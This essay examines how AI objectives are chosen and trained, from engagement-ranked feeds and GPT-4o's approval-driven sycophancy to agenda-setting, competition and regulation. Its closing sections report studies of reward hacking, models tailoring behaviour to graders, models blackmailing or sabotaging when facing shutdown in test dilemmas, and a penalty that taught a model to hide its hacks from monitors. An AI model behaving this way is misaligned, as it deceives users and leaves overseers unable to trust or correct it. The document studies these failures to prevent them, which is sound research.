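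The researchers reported that posts in the engagement feed expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how much posts normally vary, and in a bell-shaped distribution, a rise of 0.47 would move a typical post from the middle to about the 68th percentile. The posts were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations in each case. Among political posts alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. After reading posts from the engagement feed, users felt somewhat worse about their political opponents, by 0.17.

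The evidence is mixed on one defence of such a feed, that it gives people what they want. The users rated posts from the engagement feed slightly higher overall than those from the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political posts lower, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement feed. Time spent and stated preference are both evidence of what users want, and they conflict for political posts.

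Milli and colleagues then built a feed from what users said they wanted to see. They scored each of a user's roughly 20 posts 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user wanted less, and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but almost all of the improvement came from removing posts by the other political side and posts that attacked the user's own side. Posts attacking the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed.

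The flaw may be partly due to the small pool of posts, about half of which the engagement program had picked. Many posts also had the same score, and the researchers had broken these ties at random. When they instead favoured posts without hostility to the other side, the feed contained much less of that hostility and did not give users more posts from their own side. Even the choice of how to break ties was therefore a value judgement that changed what users saw.

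The audit compared two complete feeds, so its results don't isolate the effect of any single term in Twitter's objective. For example, the chronological feed drew only on accounts that the user followed. The audit also recorded people's reactions immediately after reading, which may not last, and its volunteers were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. However, it does show that engagement ranking changed the mix of posts in a way that users often disliked.

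### Approval as a reward

User approval can also be a poor objective, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. An update in April 2025 made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained the model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour, much as the weights in the feed determine the choice between posts A and B. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them.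 OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

The company's published rules for the model's behaviour explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Its intended goal was sound, and the fault lay in the objective that engineers specified to represent it.

OpenAI's tests before release also relied partly on users' approval. The company gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at measures that included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The results were good, as one would expect of a model that training had pushed towards pleasing people. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. It completed the release on a Friday, recognised the problem by Sunday and began restoring the previous version on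 Monday. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

This is weaker evidence than the hospital experiment. OpenAI had made several changes at once, including changes to how the model used memory and newer data, and described its explanation as an early assessment. Its account includes no results from retraining the model with only the thumbs signal removed. The evidence supports the claim that the reward signals contributed, but doesn't show how much.

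The case also makes it harder to trace a model's objective to a single founding choice. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, each combining many small adjustments to training. A duty to choose objectives well would have to cover all of these adjustments, including those engineers regard as minor.

### From feeds to attitudes

The main evidence against large effects comes from experiments during the 2020 US election. Academics working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, moved some users from the usual algorithmic feed to a chronological one. According to the summary in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), these users saw substantially different political content and engaged less with the platforms, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or in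 polarisation. Other experiments on Meta's platforms reduced reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources, also without measurable effects on attitudes.

These results seriously challenge the view that a feed's objective largely determines what its users believe. They also show that evidence about a feed's content cannot replace evidence about its effects on users, because a feed can contain more anger without leaving its users angrier a month later.

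But switching an algorithm off may not undo the effects it had while it was on. Gauthier and colleagues tested this on X (formerly Twitter) in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the experiment. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand. As in the Meta experiment, switching these users to the chronological feed made no significant difference to their political attitudes.

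Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithm made users' opinions on policy and current events more conservative, by about 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25.2 per cent of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some began to follow those accounts. People who later turn the algorithm off still see posts from the accounts they follow, which would help to explain why turning it off has so little effect.

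Another possible explanation is that people who had deliberately chosen the chronological feed react differently to an algorithm, and the researchers could adjust only for differences they had measured. The experiment also compared an algorithm with no algorithm, so it does not show which part of X's objective was responsible. Neither switch had a significant effect on affective polarisation (dislike of the other party and its supporters).

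More targeted changes to feeds have affected people's dislike of the other party. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 people in the summer of 2024. A language model identified political posts that expressed several kinds of partisan hostility or antidemocratic feeling. These posts made up about a tenth of the average feed. For one group the extension moved them far down the feed, and for another it added more of them. After a week, people who saw fewer felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than a control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. A switch to a chronological feed changes everything at once, so the effects of seeing more or less of particular kinds of post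 may cancel out.

The largest of the recent experiments lasted much longer, up to six months around the 2024 US election. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five rules for rearranging Facebook, Reddit and X feeds against the platforms' usual ranking, on a total of 9,386 users. One rule moved up posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, another inserted reliable news, and another favoured political posts likely to interest both Democrats and Republicans. Taken together, the rules reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees.

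That effect is small, and it was one of only three significant changes among the ten outcomes the team had decided in advance to measure. The new rules had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5 degrees with an average rise in American polarisation of 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades, so the change equals about two and a half years of that trend. The comparison illustrates the effect's size but does not show that a new ranking rule would reverse the trend.

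The live experiments therefore all indicate that ranking can modestly change political feelings or opinions, and that the result depends on what the ranking favours. They may understate the effect of changing a platform's objective. The browser extensions in these studies mostly rearranged posts that the platform's own program had already selected, and they worked only on computers, not phones. More importantly, changing the ranking for a few thousand scattered readers gives writers no reason to write differently, whereas changing it for everyone would give one to writers, newspapers and political campaigns.

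Experiments on individual users cannot measure the wider response to a new ranking objective, but a small artificial news site can reproduce part of the feedback. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* by letting each reader's choices alter what later readers saw. The wider response could make the effects of a new objective larger, as Stray and colleagues expect, or smaller if writers learn to imitate whatever the new ranking rewards.

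The experiments also bear on whether a company could afford a different objective. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in how much people used X. In the longer experiment, people spent 0.37 minutes less a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. Changes this small weaken the excuse that any move away from engagement would ruin the business. But the new rankings also led people to report slightly fewer positive experiences on the platforms. A company that adopted them would trade a little of its users' enjoyment for slightly warmer feelings between the parties, and would have to decide whether its users, or the rest of society, should have a say in that trade.

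## Responsibility for the agenda behind AI

The decision to build an AI system at all is part of the agenda behind it, and is separate from the choice of its objective. A company can switch its feed from optimizing for clicks to optimizing for readers' considered approval without reconsidering whether to have a feed. Even a system that pursues a sensible objective well can be the wrong thing to build.

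After researchers found that facial recognition programs had trouble recognising people of colour, companies such as Microsoft worked to improve their accuracy across skin tones. Equal accuracy is hard to fault as an objective, and it may spare some people a wrongful arrest. But Greene, Hoffmann and Stark's *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* cites the technologist Nabil Hassein, who asked whose interests a system that reliably identifies Black people would serve. If a police force uses the program mainly to watch Black neighbourhoods, greater accuracy makes that surveillance more effective. Engineers cannot answer Hassein by improving the program, because the question is whether anyone should build it.

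### Who sets the agenda

Money is the most obvious influence. The most advanced systems need so much data and equipment that large corporations do most of the leading work, as Greene and colleagues note. Those corporations need investors, who have their own ideas about what counts as progress. *End of Civilization News*, a post on a blog at Columbia University's mathematics department, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic spend so heavily on famous mathematical problems to attract investors. Both companies are preparing to sell shares to the public, and hundreds of billions of dollars depend on whose technology looks better. This is a critic's interpretation of their motives, but it is plausible.

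Benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare systems by score, also steer research. In The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, two OpenAI researchers treat mathematics as the key test on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The company's mission, which a host read out at an OpenAI event, is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition measures success against human workers, though a different mission might have measured how much more people could do with the system's help.

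Governments set agendas when they decide what to fund. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, criticise the European Union for treating innovation as good in itself, regardless of its kind or the alternatives it closes off. For example, officials count the jobs a programme creates without comparing them with the jobs the same money would have created elsewhere. If €10 million creates 100 jobs in one industry but would have created 150 in another, the programme looks like a success even though it led to 50 fewer jobs than the alternative.

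Published research gives a partial record of what the field has valued. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, examined 100 highly cited papers presented at two leading conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. The team read each paper line by line for how it justified the project, which qualities of the work it praised and whether it considered possible harm. They identified 59 values, and among the most common were performance, efficiency, novelty and generalisation, which means working well on new data. Only 15 per cent of the papers connected the project to a need in society, and 1 per cent discussed its potential for harm. The proportion with an author from a company rose from 24 per cent in 2008 and 2009 to 55 per cent in 2018 and 2019.

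A paper about a faster training method may leave out its social purpose because its readers are specialists, so these counts are better evidence of what earns recognition than of what researchers care about. The counts also predate 2020, when NeurIPS, one of the two conferences, began asking authors about the broader impact of their work.

Few people outside companies, universities and governments take part in setting the agenda for AI. The Asilomar AI principles are 23 voluntary commitments that came out of an invitation-only meeting in California in 2017, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) argue that the meeting promoted the institute's own priorities and assumed that the people who develop a technology are best placed to set the terms of public debate about it. The principles may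 still be good, but inviting the public to comment on them afterwards would give it little influence over the agenda. Genus and Stirling report the same complaint about public consultations on science generally, which often take place after officials and funders have made the main commitments.

Greene and colleagues found a similar limit in the content of ethics statements. They analysed seven statements from 2015 to 2018, issued by bodies that included OpenAI, the Partnership on AI (an alliance mainly of large technology companies) and a group of human rights organisations. The statements examined design closely but not business decisions, and treated the arrival of AI as inevitable. According to Greene and colleagues, none offered "not building" as an alternative. The human rights groups came closest, saying that companies should consider not deploying a system if its risk of discrimination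 is too high. When Axon, which makes police equipment, set up an ethics board, its chief executive made clear that the board could not veto the company's plans.

The finding is slightly overstated, because the Partnership's members also promised to oppose the development of AI that would violate human rights. But a promise not to break international conventions rules out very little of what a technology company might want to build.

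### Helping workers or replacing them

The economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson argue that AI's effect on jobs will depend largely on which agenda is chosen. Their 2023 policy memo, *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?*, contrasts systems that take over people's tasks with systems that make people's skills more useful or give them new tasks. For example, a program could help an electrician diagnose unfamiliar faults. The same research money could instead pay for a program that answers the electrician's phone and makes the receptionist redundant.

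Employers do not necessarily choose what is best for society. Suppose software can do a job for £97 that costs £100 in wages. An employer who automates saves £3, while the worker loses £100 of income, at least until they find another job. Taxes can also favour automation. If the software costs £110, the worker is cheaper before tax, but a tax of 25 per cent on wages and 5 per cent on software raises the costs to £125 for the worker and £115.50 for the software, so the employer automates. Those rates are close to what Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated for the United States in 2020. The 2023 memo therefore recommends more equal taxes, as well as public funding for tools that complement workers and a greater say for workers in how employers use AI.

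It is hard to tell in advance which kind of tool a general-purpose system will be. A bank can use a language model to help its clerks or to replace them, so developers cannot determine its effects alone. The argument also assumes that people will be better than machines at enough of the new tasks. AGI as OpenAI defines it would leave few such tasks. A company that adopts the goal of building it has already taken a position on the economists' question, even if nobody there intended to.

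### Answering for a direction

Genus and Stirling think that people may have to account for the motives driving innovation now, as well as for the consequences of what they did. This accountability can include impacts that nobody could reasonably have foreseen in detail, if they arise from favouring one general direction over others. For example, a developer who sets out to replace call-centre staff cannot know which towns will lose a call centre or which cafés nearby will close. On this view, the developer could still be accountable for those closures, because they result from the decision to replace staff.

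They find support in the work of David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology. Collingridge held that knowing about similar decisions may be enough to avoid big mistakes, even when nobody yet knows how the particular technology will work. The call-centre developer could look at earlier tools for replacing staff. Genus and Stirling complain that people discussing responsible innovation often skip this stage and focus more on carrying out a plan than on choosing one.

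Without some limit, innovators who are accountable for the direction of their work would be responsible for everything that ever followed from it. A reasonable limit is to hold them responsible only for the kinds of harm that their direction made more likely than an available alternative would have. The developers of the call-centre software would then be responsible for job losses, but not for burglaries by people who use it to find out which houses are empty, because the aim of replacing staff did little to make burglary more likely.

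This kind of accountability is also milder than blame. Those who chose AI's direction owe others an explanation and should listen to objections while they can still change course, but a company with good reasons may have nothing to apologise for.

### The mathematicians' declaration

In September 2026, a group of mathematicians asked AI companies to justify the direction of their work in mathematics. Days earlier, OpenAI had announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), by Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, declared that the push to solve such problems as a benchmark was harming the subject. Howlett, in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, reports that Tao had until recently been a well-known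 optimist about AI and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months before.

The medallists accepted that AI can solve major problems, but objected that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. For most of history it was a good proxy, because nobody could settle a famous question without new ideas. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified those ideas over many years until a student could learn them from a textbook. Supervisors also gave students problems to develop their skills. A model can produce the answer without any of this happening. Tao and the other signatories fear that a flood of true-or-false results, announced hastily and with poor credit to earlier work, could destroy the conditions that produce new ideas.

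OpenAI defends its agenda as useful. In *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, it argued that new discoveries may have many applications because mathematics underlies much of science. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) mentions applications in medicine and engineering. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI offered 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models. It also listed five papers by other researchers that built on a result one of its models had found in May. If mathematicians are already developing a machine's ideas, AI has not yet destroyed their opportunities for further research.

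Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, defends the agenda on different grounds in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully understood, and some human proofs run to thousands of pages that no individual can absorb. Nguyen thinks knowing what is true is valuable even when nobody yet understands why. A patient would probably value a new theorem that made a scanner work, even if nobody understood why the theorem was true. Nguyen works for one of the companies concerned, but that is no reason to dismiss the argument.

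Mathematicians also want different things. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, describes a spectrum from people who solve problems to gain understanding to people who seek understanding to solve problems. Gowers, who also holds a Fields Medal, did not want to tell the second group that their temperament was wrong. The declaration had over 7,000 signatures within a week, which shows that the worry is widespread but cannot settle what mathematics is for.

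The emphasis on output predates the AI companies. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher who wrote the other response on Proofs and Prompts, points out that universities have long judged mathematicians by their lists of publications. Doğan writes that it would be strange to spend decades rewarding output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. Universities and journals helped to choose the measure that the companies are now maximising, so they should answer for the agenda too, though this doesn't excuse the companies.

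AI companies also had some warning. In June, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, called for action on the problems that AI was creating for mathematical research. OpenAI acknowledged the signatories' concerns in August. The medallists give no measurements to support their predictions of the later harms they fear, but from June onwards a company could hardly call objections of this kind unforeseeable.

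OpenAI's response to the declaration shows that it is much easier to influence how a project is carried out than to change its goals. The company approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. They decided instead to form an independent group of nine, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), which takes no payment and, according to its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, has no power over any company's decisions. Its members include Gowers and the medallist Martin Hairer. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) insists that the group is independent and aims to represent mathematicians' interests as well as it can.

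AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) begins by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use. The rest, which drew on more than 600 survey replies, sets out how companies should release results if they continue. It recommends that they cite related work, have a computer check the proofs, disclose the prompts and the failures, and pay for efforts to understand the results without directing those efforts.

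A week later OpenAI released a large collection of results and said, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, that it had drawn on the group's advice. It published computer-checkable versions of many proofs, figures on how many problems the model had attempted, and ten summaries of the model's reasoning, and it promised to fund workshops. It also said it was important to keep testing internal models on mathematics to develop better tools for scientists. The group had therefore changed how OpenAI published, but its opening request had no visible effect. Greene and colleagues had found the same pattern in ethics statements eight years earlier.

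### Competition as an excuse

Perhaps OpenAI could not have agreed to that request. If it stopped, its rivals might solve the next famous problem and win the customers and investors who follow. The upstream argument assumes that people who set agendas are free to choose them, which many in the industry deny. In July 2026, senior employees at several leading AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

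Game theorists call this kind of situation a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies must each decide whether to race ahead or slow down and take more care. The table shows one company's profit in billions of pounds, using invented figures. The same figures apply to its rival.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 6 | 1 |
| Company races | 8 | 4 |

If its rival slows down, a company earns 8 by racing and 6 by slowing down too. If its rival races, it earns 4 by racing and 1 by slowing down. Each company therefore earns more by racing, whatever the other does. Even if neither is greedy or reckless, both race and earn 4, although both would have earned 6 if they had both slowed down.

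The table shows that restraint is expensive, but not that it is impossible. A baker whose competitors use cheap contaminated flour can still refuse to use it, and customers would not accept the price of clean flour as an excuse for poisoning them. Competitive pressure is a better excuse when the loss from restraint would be larger and the harm less serious. A small company that would go bankrupt within a month has a better excuse than a large one that would report a slower year.

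People who defend their choices by citing competition should also show that the figures are right. In the feed experiments, new ranking rules barely changed how much people used the platforms. OpenAI may also lose little by giving up the mathematics. It put the cost of finding its ten results from August at about $2,000. The company would lose publicity by stopping, but it could still train and sell models.

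That low cost does, however, support the other half of the excuse, that refusing would make no difference. If ten major results cost $2,000, some other company will produce them, or mathematicians will do so themselves once they have access to similar models. A careful company that withdraws may leave the market to careless ones, which can be a good reason to stay. But every competitor can think of itself as the careful one, so a company that gives this reason needs to show what it does differently.

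Whether a rival would have done the same harm matters much less for blame, just as a getaway driver is still guilty if another driver was available. On the test that Porter and colleagues use for causal responsibility, a company whose product did the harm was a cause of it, even if a rival's product was ready to do the same.

### Refusal, joint restraint and regulation

Companies depend on people who can refuse to work for them. Greene and colleagues mention #TechWontBuildIt, a campaign against companies that build software for war or immigrant detention. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) called the publication of over 700 files at once a demonstration of power and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Individuals can refuse immediately and without anyone's permission, but the effect depends on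 whether the company needs them. OpenAI's model had already produced the results, so mathematicians who leave can withhold their help and approval but cannot stop the proofs. They also give up whatever influence AGMAI has over how the proofs appear.

A joint agreement would deal with the dilemma more directly, by moving both companies from 4 to 6. Scientists have made such agreements before. In 1974 a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg called for a halt to research that combined genes from different organisms, which Blue and Hogan describe as leading to the first voluntary moratorium in molecular biology. About 140 scientists met the next year to agree on safety conditions, which became rules for American government funding in 1976. This precedent offers only limited encouragement for AI, because the biotechnology industry barely existed in 1974. At a follow-up meeting in 2000, participants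 thought that commercial interests had made such self-government less legitimate. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked AI developers to pause training their most powerful systems for six months, but the leading companies carried on.

By September 2026 those companies sounded more willing. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate in slowing down to improve safety. According to Huamani, the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the co-founder of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying users of the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of subscribers across the United States. They allege that the exchange was part of an illegal agreement among competitors that would leave subscribers with a worse product for their money.

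The table shows why the complaint has some merit. The same figures could describe two companies that agree to keep their prices high. Both would earn 6 instead of 4, and their customers would pay the difference. Competition law exists to keep companies in the bottom right-hand corner, where they earn less and customers usually gain. Slowing down for safety differs from fixing prices if the danger is real and the public benefits, but companies that profit from an agreement are poor judges of that. The subscribers also have to prove that there was an agreement, because four executives can praise the same idea in public without promising one another anything.

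If the suit succeeds, companies will be able to say that slowing down alone would hurt them too much and that slowing down together is illegal. They would still have a good deal of freedom, because the subscribers do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they do not object to companies asking the government for regulation either. Amodei had anticipated the legal problem and suggested that the government mediate talks between the companies, or at least enable them.

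Regulation changes the payoffs for every company at once. In the example, any penalty above £3 billion for racing makes slowing down more profitable, whatever the rival does. A company that blames competition for its racing therefore still has a duty to support fair rules that would bind its rivals too. If it lobbies against such rules, it helps maintain the pressure it complains about. National rules may not reach a rival abroad, so the employees who signed the July statement asked for government support for a global effort.

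## Why a chosen goal does not settle what a system does

A company that resisted competitive pressure and chose a sound objective would still have to train a system to pursue it. Wiener's advice to be sure of a machine's purpose applies to the choice of objective. But training can produce a system that scores well on that objective for reasons its developers did not intend, and recent experiments have found this in advanced language models.

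### What training rewards

Reinforcement learning makes a model's high-scoring answers more likely. The scores come from a grader, which may be a person, another model or a program that runs tests. In the simplest case, the score depends only on what the model produced, not on how or why.

Suppose a developer wants a model to write a program that gives the number of days in any month, and the grader checks only January, April and December. One attempt is correct for all twelve months. Another returns 30 for April and 31 for every other month. Both pass, so training reinforces both equally, but anyone who later uses the second program to look up February will get 31.

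A simplified calculation shows how such shortcuts can spread. Suppose a model tries to solve tasks properly in 90 per cent of attempts and writes programs that merely fit the tests in the other 10 per cent. Each round of training multiplies each strategy's share by its average score, then rescales the shares to total 100 per cent. If both strategies always pass, the ratio stays at 9 to 1 however long training lasts. On harder tasks, proper attempts might pass only half the time while the shortcut still always passes. The ratio then halves each round, and after four rounds the shortcut, which nobody wanted, accounts for 64 per cent of attempts.

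Real training is more complicated, but researchers have begun to measure these pressures. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many tasks. These include working out what the grader rewards, as well as what the user wants.

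### Reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend, usually by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The program that fails on February is a small example. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current models routinely write the expected test answers into their programs and play down problems with their work. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which won users' approval by flattering them, was trained on a similarly flawed reward.

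In goal misgeneralisation, the reward can be exactly right, but the system learns a different goal that produces the intended behaviour throughout training and different behaviour later. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which designers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. Across 1,000 such levels, an agent that heads for coins and one that runs right would each collect 1,000 coins, so the designers could not tell from the score which one they had. If they put the coin on the left, the second agent would still run right, away from the coin.

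The two problems need different remedies. The developer of the calendar program can stop the hack by testing all twelve months. The coin reward needs no correction, but the designers have to vary the levels so that running right no longer leads to the coin. To do that, they must first suspect that the agent may have learned to run right. An agent in a coin game could plausibly have learned only a few goals, but a language model that answers questions on every subject could have learned any number of goals that fit its training equally well.

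### Models that follow the grader

One of those goals is to satisfy the grader. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to its estimate of what the grader rewards. In one of their evaluations, the instruction was to give a random odd number, but a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

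A reward-seeking model and a model that follows its developers' intentions behave alike as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, the researchers had to change what a model believed about its grader. Putting claims about the grader in the prompt is unreliable because models can doubt them, so the researchers instead trained the model further on invented papers, news articles and textbooks written as though the claims were true.

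A single invented fact would have been ambiguous. Suppose a model absorbs the claim that graders prefer a compact style of code and begins to write that way. It may be serving the grader, or it may have inferred that users like the compact style too. The team therefore trained two copies of each model on opposite claims. For one copy, the documents said that the grader preferred the compact style and the developer preferred a longer one. For the other copy, they reversed the preferences. The measure, which the team calls the grader gap, is:

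grader gap = (rate of compact code when the grader prefers it and the developer does not) − (rate of compact code when the developer prefers it and the grader does not)

If the first copy wrote compact code 70 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the gap would be 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both preferences would score zero, and one that followed the developer would score below zero.

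The researchers applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that aimed to improve capability and included no safety training. Later versions followed the grader more often when it conflicted with users or developers. When the documents instead set users, developers and an invented European regulation against one another, the gaps stayed small. Training had apparently made the model more responsive to graders in particular rather than to authority in general.

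The team also tested honesty. In one scenario, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found it could not finish its task without the tool. The documents had said either that graders reward finishing the task or that they reward admitting failure, and this difference affected the late version's honesty much more than the early version's. The same was true when a model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

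The researchers checked the measure on models whose tendencies they already knew. One model that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards had an average gap of 86 points on one coding test, compared with 33 for the unmodified version. A second, weaker reward hacker showed a much smaller change, which matched Redwood's own assessment.

These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to follow its grader, at least when nobody trains against that tendency. They do not show how strong the tendency is in models released after safety training. A company might not find out, because a model that follows its grader will do well on a safety test it recognises and may behave differently when it believes nobody is scoring it. Training it to behave better under observation could just teach it more about what observers reward.

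### Which training carries over

Safety training can change behaviour in new situations, but the most obvious method worked poorly at Anthropic. In 2025 the company reported that models from several developers, including its own Claude models, sometimes behaved very unethically in fictional dilemmas. For example, a model about to be shut down might find evidence of an engineer's affair and use it as blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of preventing such behaviour.

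They think the main cause was a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in good conduct consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools for acting by itself, such as e-mail. In an unfamiliar situation, it seems to have fallen back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous machines. It misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

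The first remedy was to train the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the AI did nothing wrong. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour across three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model processes.

| Added training data | Approximate size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
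| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good actions and ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

Examples of good actions alone helped only a little, even though they closely resembled the tests. Adding the reasons for those actions helped much more. In the advice data, a person faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. This data resembled the tests least but was the most efficient. The quality of the advice also mattered. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

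The researchers then ran a broader automated audit of situations unlike the dilemmas. Training on dilemmas similar to the tests had not reduced misbehaviour in those situations, while the model trained on advice did best overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had already released, had this weakness. It was trained on artificial dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in very different situations. Training directly on a test can therefore improve the score while making the test less useful as a warning of misbehaviour.

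Training on other kinds of material also improved behaviour in situations the material did not cover. Documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs behaving well, cut one blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety exercises also helped, even though the model never needed the tools. The researchers do not fully understand why some of these methods work, and they do not claim that the methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards when its training encourages it.

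Anthropic wanted honest, harmless behaviour throughout these experiments, but the results ranged from 22 per cent to 1 per cent depending on how it pursued that goal. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) similarly found, in *Model Spec Midtraining*, that two models could go through identical alignment fine-tuning, the late stage of training meant to instil good conduct, and end up with different values. The difference came from documents about the intended values that the models had trained on earlier.

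Developers cannot always remove a fault by deleting the training examples that seem to cause it. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied blackmail and confusion about dates in models at Google DeepMind. They traced both faults largely to the "teacher", an existing model that had written the example answers. Dropping some small sets of prompts left the faults in place, but having a different teacher answer those same prompts removed the faults. Developers would not have found this fix by reading the examples for signs of blackmail.

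### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for misconduct. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Anca Dragan and Raluca Ada Popa, Google, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any product. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

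During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of its hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

Suppose the model began with 100 hacks, and the number rose by 26 per cent, as those features did. It would end with 126 hacks, about 46 of them unmentioned, up from 11 at the start. The number mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer who relied on counting suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown.

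In a comparable run where the grader had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports the explanation that the penalty taught the model to stop mentioning hacks, though the evidence comes from two small runs. Discouraging shortcuts was a reasonable goal. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

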